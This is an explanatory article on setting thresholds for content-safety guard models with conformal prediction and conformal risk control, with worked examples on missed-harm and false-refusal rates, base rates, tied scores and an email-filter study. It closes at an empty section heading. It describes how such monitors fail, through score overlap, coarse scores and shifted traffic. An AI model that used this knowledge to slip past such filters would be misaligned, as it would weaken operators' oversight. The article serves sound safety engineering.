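# Conformal and risk-controlling guarantees for content safety thresholds

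## Guard models, thresholds and their two kinds of error

A guard model is a classifier, or a language model working from a written instruction, that judges whether text is harmful. Companies that run chat assistants and other applications on large language models use guards to screen what users send and what the main model writes back. Many guards produce a harm score, and the application blocks the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold, λ.

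Operators usually pick λ by trying values on labelled examples until the errors look acceptable. Conformal prediction and two related methods, conformal risk control and learn-then-test, instead compute the threshold (or some other setting) from labelled examples, with a proof that an error rate will stay under a chosen limit. An operator could then say that the guard misses at most 5% of harmful prompts, and also say how far to trust that statement. Whether the statement can be true of a content filter, whose traffic changes and whose opponents try to get past it, depends on what the proof bounds and what it assumes. The error rate must be defined first, because two quantities that are both called "the rate of missed harm" can differ a hundredfold on the same traffic.

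### What a guard model returns

Let s(x) be the score that a guard gives to a text x, where a higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful. Given a threshold λ, the system flags x if s(x) ≥ λ and otherwise lets it through. Flagging may mean blocking the text or sending it to a human reviewer.

According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, its moderation service for developers gives each input a continuous score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, along with a yes/no flag. For one frame of a war film, the guide shows 0.86 for violence, flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, not flagged. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block, so they choose λ themselves. The share of images scored 0.86 that are violent is not necessarily 86%, and threshold methods don't require it to be. They use only the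 order of the scores, so a badly overconfident guard can still work well as long as harmful texts mostly rank above harmless ones.

Some guards score a response token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), so the operator needs a rule for combining the scores. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on a guard for model responses, describes a rule for its base model that flags the response if any token scores at least 0.91 or if three in a row score at least 0.86. "The threshold" here therefore refers to two cut-offs and a run length.

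Other services return only a few levels. Microsoft's *Harm categories* guide for Azure AI Content Safety describes a severity scale for text from 0 to 7, which a developer can reduce to 0, 2, 4 and 6. A companion page, *Content filter severity levels*, describes a filter with the levels safe, low, medium and high. Text at the safe level always passes, which leaves three usable thresholds and the option to turn the filter off. The error rate of such a guard changes in jumps as the threshold moves. Suppose that flagging from "medium" upwards misses 12% of harmful text and flagging from "low" upwards misses 2%. No setting gives a rate in between, so an operator who needs 5% or less has to choose "low" and accept the extra false alarms.

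The direction of a threshold is also easy to confuse. The companion page's table calls Low the least restrictive setting and High the most restrictive, but these labels appear to be swapped, since Low flags everything from mild material upwards and High flags only the worst. An operator who followed the labels would loosen the filter while trying to tighten it.

Finally, some guards answer only yes or no. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, describe the usual form, in which a general-purpose language model is given a moderation instruction and replies with accept or reject. One could build a score from the probability the model gave to its answer, but Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, note that many hosted models don't expose such probabilities: Anthropic's Claude interface has no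 parameter for them, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. Without a score, the operator has no threshold λ to adjust but can still change the instruction, which is why Jawad and colleagues search over instructions.

### Two error rates and the threshold between them

A guard can let harmful content through or flag harmless content. The missed-harm rate is the share of harmful items that the guard lets through, and the false-refusal rate is the share of harmless items that it flags:

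- missed-harm rate: M(λ) = P( s(X) < λ | X is harmful )
- false-refusal rate: F(λ) = P( s(X) ≥ λ | X is harmless )

The vertical bar means "given that", so the first rate is computed over harmful items only and the second over harmless items only. Kuamr and colleagues define both of their error rates this way. So do Jawad and colleagues, who use the terms "missed-attack rate" and "benign pass rate", the latter being one minus F(λ).

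Lowering λ never raises the miss rate and never lowers the false refusal rate. If the threshold moves from 0.7 to 0.6, the only change is that the guard now flags texts that score between the two values. The harmful ones among them stop being misses and the harmless ones become false refusals. In practice, the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap, because a nurse asking about overdoses and a lawyer describing an assault use much the same words as someone with bad intentions. Without that overlap, a threshold set between the two groups' scores would avoid both errors.

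Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company that sells guardrails, hypothesize that any attempt to reduce missed harm must reduce usefulness or cause more false refusals. Something close to this is true by construction for a single guard with an adjustable threshold. But a better-trained guard can have lower rates of both errors than a worse one, and no rule for choosing a threshold will produce that improvement.

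Jawad and colleagues note that a missed malicious request can expose the system behind the guard to an attack, while a wrongly blocked request mostly annoys a user. Operators therefore tend to want to strictly cap one error rate and make the other as low as possible, rather than optimize a single blended score.

### Ten thousand prompts, one hundred of them harmful

The following made-up numbers show how a guard behaves at five thresholds in an application that receives 10,000 prompts, 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless.

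| Threshold λ | Harmful prompts missed (of 100) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 9,900) | Missed harm as a share of all traffic | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above every score | 100 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 1.00% | no flags |
| 0.9 | 40 (40%) | 99 (1%) | 0.40% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 10 (10%) | 495 (5%) | 0.10% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 2 (2%) | 1,980 (20%) | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 0 (0%) | 9,900 (100%) | 0.00% | 1% |

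In the first row the guard flags nothing. It might as well be switched off, and its missed-harm rate is 100%. Yet only 1% of all traffic is both harmful and missed, because only 1% of all traffic is harmful to begin with. If π is the harmful share of traffic, then

P( harmful and missed ) = π × M(λ),

which can never exceed π. A vendor who certified that "no more than 2% of traffic is harmful content that our guard let through" would be telling the truth about this application with the guard unplugged. To force the missed-harm rate down to 5% through a bound on the whole-traffic share, the bound would have to be 0.05%, or five prompts in ten thousand. The vendor would also have to know π, and π changes from week to week.

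The choice of denominator matters only for the rare class. At λ = 0.7, false refusals are 5% of harmless prompts and 4.95% of all prompts, so it makes little difference which figure the certificate uses.

Overall accuracy is misleading in the same way. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) write a classifier's total error as the sum of its two within-class errors, weighted by the shares of the two classes. In the example, the weights are 0.01 and 0.99. The guard at λ = 0.7 makes 505 mistakes in 10,000, an error of 5.05%. A guard that flags nothing makes only 100, an error of 1%, so tuning λ for accuracy on this table would amount to turning the guard off.

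The last column gives the precision of the flags, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. At λ = 0.7 the guard catches 90 of the 100 harmful prompts but also flags 495 harmless ones, so 90 of 585 flags are right, or 15%. Precision is this low because the base rate, π, is low. A guard with the same two error rates would have a precision of 95% on a test set that is half harmful. Ignoring the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy, and it is an easy mistake to make with test sets because they tend to hold far more harmful material than real traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee that an AI agent's actions will end in something unethical, pairs each unethical sequence with an ethical one, so a monitor should catch half of its sequences.

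Real base rates can be much lower than the 1% in the table. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". The heise online article *ChatGPT* reports the company's estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Those messages are not harmful content in the sense used here, but the same arithmetic applies. In a million messages, a detector that caught 90% of the messages with such signs and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise 90 correct flags and almost 50,000 wrong ones.

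Even with a proven limit on the missed-harm rate, an operator also needs the false-refusal rate and the base rate of harmful content to estimate how many flags will be correct.

### Why a threshold tuned to 5% may miss more than 5%

Suppose the operator gathers 100 harmful prompts as a validation set and picks the highest λ at which the guard misses no more than 5 of them. The measured missed-harm rate is 5%, but the rate on next month's harmful prompts may differ, even if they come from the same source.

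Tong and colleagues tested this habit in a simulation, where they could know the true error. They drew 1,000 data points, half from each of two overlapping bell curves, and chose the lowest cut-off at which no more than 5% of one class fell on the wrong side. They repeated this on 1,000 fresh data sets. Only about half of the resulting cut-offs had a true error below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and averages the error over them, did no better. Overfitting in the usual sense can't explain the result, because they used each data point as its own score and trained no model.

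The reason is that the procedure sets the missed-harm rate in the sample exactly at the limit, which leaves no margin for sampling error. With 100 harmful examples, the operator's rule puts λ at the sixth-lowest score, so that five scores lie below it (assuming no ties). Let q be the score below which exactly 5% of all harmful traffic falls. The chosen λ is too high whenever it is above q, which happens when five or fewer of the 100 examples score below q. Each example has a 5% chance of scoring below q, so the binomial formula gives a 62% probability of five or fewer. The tuned threshold is therefore more likely than not to break the limit it appears to meet. By the same calculation, the true missed-harm rate is above 8% about 18% of the time.

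A larger validation set makes the overshoot smaller, but the chance of some overshoot stays near one half, as it did in the simulation, which set each cut-off using about 500 examples.

### What a guarantee would add

A guarantee replaces "the guard missed 5% in our test" with a statement about content that nobody has seen yet. It has a few ingredients. The calibration set is a collection of n labelled examples, kept out of the guard's training, from which a procedure computes λ. The target error rate α is the limit that the operator wants to respect, for instance 5%. The last ingredient, δ, deals with bad luck in the calibration set. An operator who repeated the whole exercise many times, with fresh labelled examples and a freshly computed threshold each time, would now and then draw an unrepresentative set and end up with a bad λ. A guarantee with δ = 0.10 means that this happens in at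 most 10% of the repetitions:

P( M(λ) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability runs over the possible calibration sets. Tong and colleagues ask for the same thing from the other side, namely that the chance of the true error exceeding α be at most δ. Not every guarantee has a δ. The simplest procedure, which places λ at a particular rank among the calibration scores, bounds an average over calibration sets instead.

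In a bound on the missed-harm rate, n counts only harmful examples. Jawad and colleagues split their certification data by label and use only the malicious part to bound missed attacks. The guarantee therefore takes a lot of labelling, since an operator who labelled all 10,000 prompts in the example above would get only 100 usable ones. The threshold is also specific to the guard that produced the scores. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration.

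Nearly every paper on the subject uses the terms "finite-sample" and "distribution-free". "Finite-sample" means that the bound holds at the actual sample size n, whether that is 50 or 50,000. Many textbook confidence intervals are accurate only as n grows without limit, and they can be badly off when the error is rare and the sample is small. With a finite-sample method, a small n leads to a more cautious threshold and so to more false refusals. "Distribution-free" means that the proof assumes no particular shape for the scores, such as a bell curve, so the bound holds even if the guard is inaccurate.

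Jawad and colleagues write that their guarantee is "finite-sample and distribution-free, but it is not unconditional". The usual condition is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the new one does not depend on their order. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on filtering the sampled answers of language models, states this condition in its summary of conformal prediction.

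The guarantee holds however poor the guard is, so it does not ensure that the guard is useful. If a guard's scores are random noise and the missed-harm rate must be at most 5%, a valid procedure will set a threshold that flags about 95% of all prompts. In the traffic above, that means flagging roughly 9,400 of the 9,900 harmless prompts.

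## How a conformal threshold bounds one error rate

An operator who tunes λ until exactly 5% of the harmful validation prompts get through has roughly an even chance of missing more than 5% afterwards. Conformal prediction uses the same sorted list of scores but puts the threshold one place lower. This small shift allows a proof that holds for any guard. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and their collaborators in the late 1990s. The method usually produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A guard needs only one part of it, the conformal threshold, which is a cut-off at a particular rank among the calibration scores.

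### The rule and the rank argument

Suppose the operator wants to miss at most a share α of harmful texts. The operator gathers n harmful texts that played no part in training the guard and has the guard score them. Three steps remain:

1. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compute k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.
3. Set λ to the k-th lowest score and flag every text that scores λ or more.

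A new harmful text gets through only if it scores below λ. The claim is that

P( s(X_new) < λ | X_new is harmful ) ≤ k / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For example, suppose an operator has three harmful calibration texts and then receives a fourth harmful text from the same source. If the fourth differs from the others only in having come last, each of the four is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new text scores below the other three with probability 1/4. An operator who sets λ at the lowest calibration score therefore misses the new text with probability 1/4, and one who sets it at the second lowest misses it with probability 2/4.

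The sorted scores of n texts leave n + 1 gaps, counting the one below the lowest score and the one above the highest. The new score is equally likely to land in any of them, and k of the gaps lie below the k-th lowest score, so the chance of a miss is k/(n + 1). Because step 2 rounds down, k is at most α(n + 1), and the chance of a miss is at most α. The guarantee is distribution-free because the argument uses only the order of the scores.

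With n = 500 harmful texts and α = 0.05, α(n + 1) is 25.05, so k = 25. The threshold is the 25th-lowest score, 24 calibration texts fall below it, and the bound on the chance of a miss is 25/501, or 4.99%. An operator who tuned the threshold to allow 25 misses in 500 would have chosen the 26th-lowest score, where the chance of a miss is 26/501, or 5.19%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the correction as still counting errors on the calibration set, but against a slightly stricter limit, α − (1 − α)/n, which here is 4.81%.

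The bound holds on average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new text, so for one particular calibration set the true missed-harm rate can be above or below 5%.

Robotics researchers use the same rule. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calibrate on actions known to be unsafe and refuse any planned action whose danger score reaches the k-th lowest calibration score. They compared three filter designs at the same target. A better scorer doesn't change the bound on missed dangers, which was the same for all three, but it does reduce refusals of safe actions. The filter that used a separate network trained only on safety labels refused the fewest.

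"Calibration" can also mean correcting scores so that they work as probabilities, which does little for a conformal threshold. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tests a gate that decides which inputs a simpler model may handle. Three standard corrections to the gate's scores cut the average gap between stated and actual probabilities from 0.18 to 0.06, but changed the share of inputs it could send to the simpler model by at most 2.5 percentage points. How well the scores ranked the inputs mattered far more.

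### Too few examples

If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), then k rounds down to zero and no calibration score is low enough to serve as the threshold. Even the lowest score misses the new text whenever that text ranks below it, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1), more than α. A lower cut-off might work in practice, but the rank argument gives no bound for it. The only setting left with a guarantee is a λ below every possible score, at which the guard flags everything.

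The smallest usable calibration set therefore has 1/α − 1 harmful texts, which is 19 for a 5% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. If 1% of traffic is harmful, labellers would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 999 harmful ones. At the minimum size, the threshold is the score of the least suspicious harmful text in the set, so one unusually mild text can make the guard flag a large part of the harmless traffic.

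Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, prove that using the ranks more cleverly would not help much. Any warning system that uses only the order of the scores, and whose guarantee must hold for every distribution, raises a false alarm on at least 1 − (n + 1)α of safe cases. With nine dangerous examples and a 5% limit, that is half of the safe cases. A system could reach that figure by tossing a coin, flagging everything on heads and using the lowest calibration score as the threshold on tails.

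In their experience, a modest margin over the minimum number of dangerous examples is enough, with about 30 sufficing for a 5% limit. Most of their experiments, on recorded driving and robotic grasping, used about 50. The share of dangerous situations without a warning stayed under the bound, and in many set-ups fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a warning. Giving the system a worse danger score increased false alarms but not missed dangers. Harmful and harmless prompts probably overlap more than crashes and ordinary driving do, so the low false-alarm rate may not carry over to content guards.

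### The mirror rule and the conformal p-value

To limit false refusals instead, the operator calibrates on n harmless texts. Let j = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ and set λ just above the j-th highest harmless score. By the same argument about gaps, a new harmless text scores above that point with probability at most j/(n + 1). Too few examples cause the opposite failure, because j is zero and the guard can flag nothing.

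Harmless text is much easier to collect than harmful text, and some scorers can be trained on it alone. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from safe inputs what a language model's internal activity normally looks like and scores new inputs by their distance from it. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the simpler version of the method ranked an unsafe input above a safe one 93.7% of the time, against 97.2% for a classifier trained on both kinds. An operator could apply the mirror rule to such a score and certify the false-refusal rate without any harmful examples, but the certificate would not cover missed harm.

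Small sets of harmless examples are also a problem. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tests guard models on instructions to robots, resetting each guard's threshold so that it flags one of 71 harmless instructions. The researchers did not use a conformal rule, but 71 examples could not have supported any conformal limit below 1/72, or 1.4%. Because one or two instructions determined each threshold, they also resampled the 71 when computing confidence intervals.

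The mirror rule has an equivalent form that gives every text a number of its own. The conformal p-value of a text x is

p(x) = ( 1 + number of harmless calibration scores ≥ s(x) ) / ( n + 1 ).

If 9 of 2,000 harmless calibration texts score at least as high as x, then p(x) = 10/2,001, about 0.5%. Flagging x whenever p(x) ≤ α gives the same decisions as the mirror rule, so a harmless text has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. A p-value of 0.5% means that few harmless texts get a guard score this high. It is not the probability that x is harmless, which also depends on how common harm is in the traffic. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use the same construction in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* to find data points that don't belong with a clean reference set.

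The rule for missed harm also has a p-value, computed from the number of harmful calibration scores at or below s(x). The guard lets a text through only if that p-value is at most α, which means the text's score is unusually low for a harmful text.

An operator with calibration data for both harmful and benign texts can compute λ_H, the highest threshold that the missed-harm limit allows, and λ_B, the lowest that the false-refusal limit allows. If λ_B is at or below λ_H, any threshold between them meets both limits. Probably more often, the two groups' scores overlap so much that λ_B is higher than λ_H, and no single threshold meets both limits. The guard can then allow texts that score below λ_H, block those at or above λ_B, and abstain on the rest, which go to reviewers. Both bounds still hold, and the reviewers' workload depends on how well the guard separates harmful from benign texts.

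### Tied scores

The argument about gaps assumed that no two scores are equal. Guards often return equal scores, and then the bound holds only if the rule breaks ties cautiously.

Suppose a guard rates 10 of 500 harmful calibration texts "safe", 50 "low" and the rest higher. For a 5% limit, k is 25, and the 25th-lowest score is "low". Flagging texts rated "low" or higher misses only those rated "safe", about 2%. If the code uses "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", the guard also misses the 50 texts rated "low", which raises the miss rate to about 12%. To limit false refusals, ties must go unflagged instead, so the mirror rule sets λ above the j-th highest harmless score and the p-value counts ties against flagging.

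Ties resolved this way never break the guarantee, but they can push the chance of a miss far below the target. Without ties, that chance is exactly k/(n + 1), which Angelopoulos and colleagues show is less than 1/(n + 1) below the target. With ties, according to a lemma that *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction* (2025) restates, the gap can be as large as the size of the largest group of equal scores divided by n + 1. If 200 of 2,000 calibration texts share a score, an operator who sets a 10% target may get almost no misses but far more errors of the other kind.

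Luo and colleagues' algorithm splits groups of tied texts at random, which brings the error rate back close to the target. But the same text may then be blocked one time and allowed the next.

### What the argument assumes

Set out as premises and a conclusion, a certificate for missed harm reads as follows:

1. The operator froze the scorer before calibration.
2. The labels are right, so every calibration text labelled harmful is harmful in the sense that the certificate intends.
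3. The calibration texts and the new harmful text in deployment are exchangeable.
4. The certificate covers one decision about one new text.
5. Therefore the guard misses that text with probability at most k/(n + 1), and so at most α.

The conclusion follows from the premises by the rank argument, so any doubt about a certificate must be about a premise. Later sections test the premises.

Freezing the scorer means fixing the model's weights and, for a prompted guard, the wording of the instruction, the sampling settings and any averaging over runs. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of an analyst who compares two models on the calibration set and keeps the more accurate one. The usual guarantee no longer applies, because part of the chosen model's lead is due to chance and won't carry over to the next example. An operator who rewrites a guard's instruction until it performs well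 on the calibration prompts makes the same mistake.

Labeling errors can move λ in either direction. Harmless texts mislabeled as harmful tend to score low, so including them in the harmful calibration set lowers λ, which causes more false refusals but fewer missed harmful texts. If annotators overlook subtly harmful texts, the set lacks the harmful texts that score lowest, and λ ends up too high.

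Exchangeability holds if the calibration texts and the new text are drawn independently from one distribution. But two sets of harmless text can easily differ. In the robot-instruction study, when the thresholds were loosened until 7 of the 71 harmless instructions were flagged (10%), the guards flagged up to 13 of 51 harmless control instructions (25%).

The limit to one decision matters because every decision uses the same λ, so an unlucky calibration set yields a threshold that is wrong for all the traffic that follows. Bates and colleagues calculate that two p-values from the same calibration set have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.2% for n = 500. This small correlation can have a large effect when many p-values are combined. They show this with Fisher's test, a standard way to pool p-values, which they use to test whether a batch contains any outliers. With a large calibration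 set and a batch three times its size, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one 20.5% of the time.

Luo and colleagues compare a driver with a company that runs a fleet. Most drivers will face at most one imminent collision, so a bound on the chance of failure in that one event is enough for them. The company faces many, and its failures may occur in clusters. The operator of a guard is in the company's position, while someone who might be hurt by one particular harmful answer is closer to the driver's.

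### ConformalGuard, a trial on email

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied the mirror rule to language-model classifiers and compared it with the usual ways of setting a threshold. The classifiers had to separate phishing and spam from legitimate email, which is only a stand-in for detecting harmful content. Of the unwanted emails, 71% were spam and 29% phishing, and the corpus contained no chatbot requests. The structure is the same, however, because a model returns a suspicion score and a threshold turns that score into an action.

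The corpus held 39,935 public emails. The researchers set aside 2,000 legitimate ones for calibration and tested on 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted ones. One scorer was BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned on 26,202 emails. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they asked for a probability of phishing. The target was to flag at most 1% of legitimate email, so j = ⌊0.01 × 2,001⌋ = 20.

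The three rival methods all used a separate validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails. The first tuned a threshold on the raw scores. The second, temperature scaling, rescales all the scores by one fitted number. The third, isotonic regression, maps scores to probabilities with a fitted step function that never decreases. Each cell gives the share of legitimate email flagged, then the share of unwanted email caught (the recall).

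| Scorer | Distinct scores | Tuned threshold | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% / 99.6% | 0.8% / 99.6% | 1.3% / 99.7% | 0.6% / 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% / 93.8% | 4.0% / 93.8% | 4.0% / 93.8% | 0.8% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% / 88.7% | 1.5% / 88.7% | 1.5% / 88.7% | 0.1% / 56.4% |

Only the conformal threshold stayed under the 1% limit for all three scorers. It made little difference for BERT, since the tuned threshold was already under the limit. In a simulated inbox with 2% unwanted email, the conformal threshold cut BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails and raised the share of correct flags from 71% to 78%.

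The 4.0% for Claude is weaker evidence for the conformal method than it looks, because sampling noise cannot explain it. At a true rate of 4%, about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails would have scored at or above the cut-off, but a limit of 1% allows only 17. Either the validation emails differed from the test emails or, more likely, the cut-off fell on a large group of tied scores and the guard flagged the whole group. If ties were the cause, an operator who counted the flagged validation emails would have noticed and moved the threshold. Bista and colleagues point out that a raw threshold chosen with knowledge of the test labels could match the conformal one exactly, since both act on the same ranking.

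GPT-4o's recall dropped because it returned only ten different scores, four from 0 to 0.3 and six from 0.7 to 1, which left only ten possible thresholds. One threshold flagged 0.1% of legitimate email and caught 56.4% of unwanted email. The next looser one that the study reports flagged 1.5% and caught 88.7%. The 1% limit fell between them, so the rule had to use the stricter threshold, which let about 1,300 more unwanted emails through. Claude had the same problem, with identical results for limits of 1% and 5%. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression could not help, because neither can separate two emails with the same score. Bista and colleagues conclude that they would reject GPT-4o as a scorer at the 1% limit. They are right to do so, because the filter misses too much unwanted email to be worth running, even though its certificate is valid.

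Finer scores recovered some of the loss. The researchers ran GPT-4o again with random variation in its answers switched on. A single run gave 33 distinct scores but caught only 28.5% of unwanted email, half as much as the ten-valued version, so extra values don't help if they are mostly noise. The average of three runs had 105 distinct values and caught 73.2%, while flagging 0.5% of legitimate email. A threshold tuned on the same averaged scores still flagged 1.9%. Averaging requires three model calls per email, and the operator has to freeze it as part of the scorer.

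Random tie-breaking raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0%, with 1.1% of legitimate email flagged on the test set. But 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw, and two draws disagreed on 7.0% of emails. This would make it hard for an analyst to justify why the filter blocked a message.

ConformalGuard sorts emails by p-value into four levels of response. It clears emails above 10%, sends those between 1% and 10% to an analyst and those between 0.5% and 1% to a specialist, and blocks the rest automatically. The bounds are cumulative, so at most 10% of legitimate emails are reviewed or blocked, and at most 0.5% are blocked. These bounds don't limit the share of phishing emails that get through. To bound that share, the researchers would have needed the first rule and a calibration set of phishing emails.

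They also varied the size of the calibration set for BERT, drawing smaller samples from the 2,000 emails. The average share of legitimate email flagged was 0.6% at every size, but the results varied more between draws when the samples were small. At n = 100, j is 1, so the threshold depends on the single most suspicious legitimate email. The standard deviation was 0.6 points at that size, and some draws went over the 1% limit. It fell to 0.3 points at n = 500 and 0.2 at n = 1,000. The study lists a deviation of zero for the full 2,000 because there was only one such set to draw. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples, about ten times the minimum of 99 that the formula requires for a 1% limit.

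## Average guarantees and high-confidence guarantees

With 500 harmful calibration texts and a 5% limit, the conformal threshold is the 25th-lowest score, and a new harmful text gets through with probability at most 4.99%, averaged over possible calibration sets. But an operator usually draws one calibration set, computes one threshold λ and uses it for months. The relevant figure is then that threshold's own missed-harm rate M(λ), which may be 4% or 6%. The operator cannot tell which from the calibration set alone.

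### One calibration set, one missed-harm rate

If the operator draws the harmful texts independently from one distribution and no two scores tie, the spread of M(λ) has an exact formula. The threshold λ misses more than 5% of harmful texts when it lies above q, the score below which exactly 5% of harmful traffic falls. This happens when 24 or fewer of the 500 calibration texts score below q. As with the tuned threshold, the binomial formula gives the probability, which is 47%.

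Repeating this calculation for every other limit gives the whole distribution of M(λ), which is Beta(25, 476). A Beta(a, b) distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has mean a/(a + b). Here the mean is 25/501, or 4.99%, as in the rank argument, and the standard deviation is about one percentage point. About 70% of calibration sets lead to a true rate between 4% and 6%, about 15% to a rate above 6%, and about 3% to a rate above 7%. In general, a threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores has a missed-harm rate that follows Beta(k, n − k + 1).

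A larger calibration set narrows the curve but leaves its centre just under the limit. With 5,000 harmful texts, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points, but the true rate still exceeds 5% for about 49% of calibration sets.

The difference between the two guarantees matters more to an operator who calibrates once than to one who recalibrates every week on fresh labels. With weekly recalibration, the miss rate will be above the target in some weeks and below it in others, and these deviations roughly cancel over time. An operator who calibrates once keeps the threshold from a single calibration sample, so its error doesn't average out. A customer who reads "misses at most 5% of harmful prompts" will probably take it as a claim about the threshold now running. That claim has a 47% chance of being false, though when it is false, the miss rate is usually only slightly above 5%.

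### Conformal risk control for graded harm

The conformal threshold handles only errors that either happen or don't, but many harms vary in severity. Missing working instructions for a nerve agent is worse than missing a crude insult. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to bound the expected value of a graded loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published the theorem in *Conformal Risk Control* (2024), after first circulating it in 2022.

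Let L_i(λ) be the loss that the guard incurs on calibration text i when the threshold is λ. The theorem has four conditions:

1. Each loss can only stay the same or grow as λ rises, since a higher threshold lets more through. (There is also a technical condition on which side of a jump the loss takes its value, which the rule "flag at λ or above" satisfies.)
2. No loss ever exceeds a known ceiling B.
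3. The most cautious setting, which flags everything, brings every loss down to α or less.
4. The n calibration losses and the loss on the new text are exchangeable.

The operator then picks the highest λ for which

( L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and flags everything if no λ qualifies. The theorem states that the expected loss on the new text is at most α. Like the conformal bound, it averages over calibration sets as well as over new texts.

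The proof starts with an operator who can see the new text's loss and picks the highest threshold, λ′, at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. The value of λ′ depends only on the collection of losses, not their order, and by exchangeability the new text is equally likely to be any member of that collection. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore the average, which is at most α. The real operator can't see the new loss and uses the worst case, B, instead. The resulting threshold is at most λ′, and lowering the threshold never increases the loss, so the bound also holds for the real operator's threshold.

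For a yes-or-no loss, the rule gives the conformal threshold. The loss is 1 if the guard misses the text and 0 if it doesn't, and B is 1. With n = 500 and α = 0.05, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/501 ≤ 0.05, which allows at most 24 misses, so λ is the 25th-lowest score.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on losses that the rank argument doesn't cover. In one experiment, a model marked the pixels it identified as gut polyp in medical images, and the loss was the fraction of polyp pixels it missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a 10% target and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points between splits. If the spread was roughly bell-shaped, around 45% of the splits ended above the target, although some of that spread comes from the test sets, which had only 781 images each. A guard that cuts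 harmful passages out of long documents would have the same kind of loss, the fraction of harmful passages left in.

#### Severity weights

For a guard that allows or blocks whole texts, the natural graded loss is a severity weight between 0 and 1 if the guard misses the text, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the 500 harmful calibration texts consist of 400 mild ones with weight 0.1, 80 moderate ones with weight 0.5 and 20 severe ones with weight 1. With a limit of 5%, the rule allows the missed texts a total weight of at most 24.05.

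Very different sets of missed texts can add up to that total. If the lowest-scoring texts are all mild, the guard may miss 240 of them. If the severe texts score lowest, it may miss all 20 of them and 40 mild ones, which also add up to 24, and the certificate is just as valid. The limit of 0.05 is also looser than it sounds, because the weights of all 500 texts add up to only 100. A guard that flags nothing therefore has an average loss of 0.2, and meeting the limit requires it to remove only three quarters of the total severity.

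An operator who cares most about severe misses can set a separate limit for them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if an operator computes a threshold for each limit and deploys the most cautious one, every limit holds. In the example, the 20 severe texts are just enough for a 5% limit on severe misses, which requires at least 19. The severity weights could then apply to everything else.

A higher ceiling B also requires a larger n. Suppose an operator gives mild harm a weight of 1 and the worst harm a weight of 100, and wants the average loss to be at most 0.05, which is the loss if the guard misses 5% of harmful texts and all the missed texts are mild. The rule adds B/(n + 1) to the average, so it must flag everything until n reaches 1,999. The rule gives no guarantee without a ceiling. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021)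 shows that no useful upper bound on an average loss exists if the losses can be arbitrarily large and nothing else limits their distribution, because a finite sample may not contain a rare, enormous loss. An operator who wanted to weight harm by the number of people hurt would have to cap the count.

#### Losses that go up and down

The first condition matters too. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss that is not monotone (it rises and falls as the threshold moves), for which the rule's expected loss comes as close to B as one likes, whatever α is. A guard operator could choose a non-monotone loss by accident. For example, if the loss adds 1 for every missed harmful text and 0.2 for every false refusal, raising λ increases the first part and reduces the second.

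Angelopoulos and colleagues address this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This does little for a loss that includes false refusals, because the most cautious threshold flags every harmless text. The adjusted loss of a harmless text is therefore 0.2 at every threshold, and the operator might as well leave false refusals out of the loss. Learn-then-test can handle such losses, but it requires a correction for testing many settings.

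### Making the bound hold for nearly every calibration set

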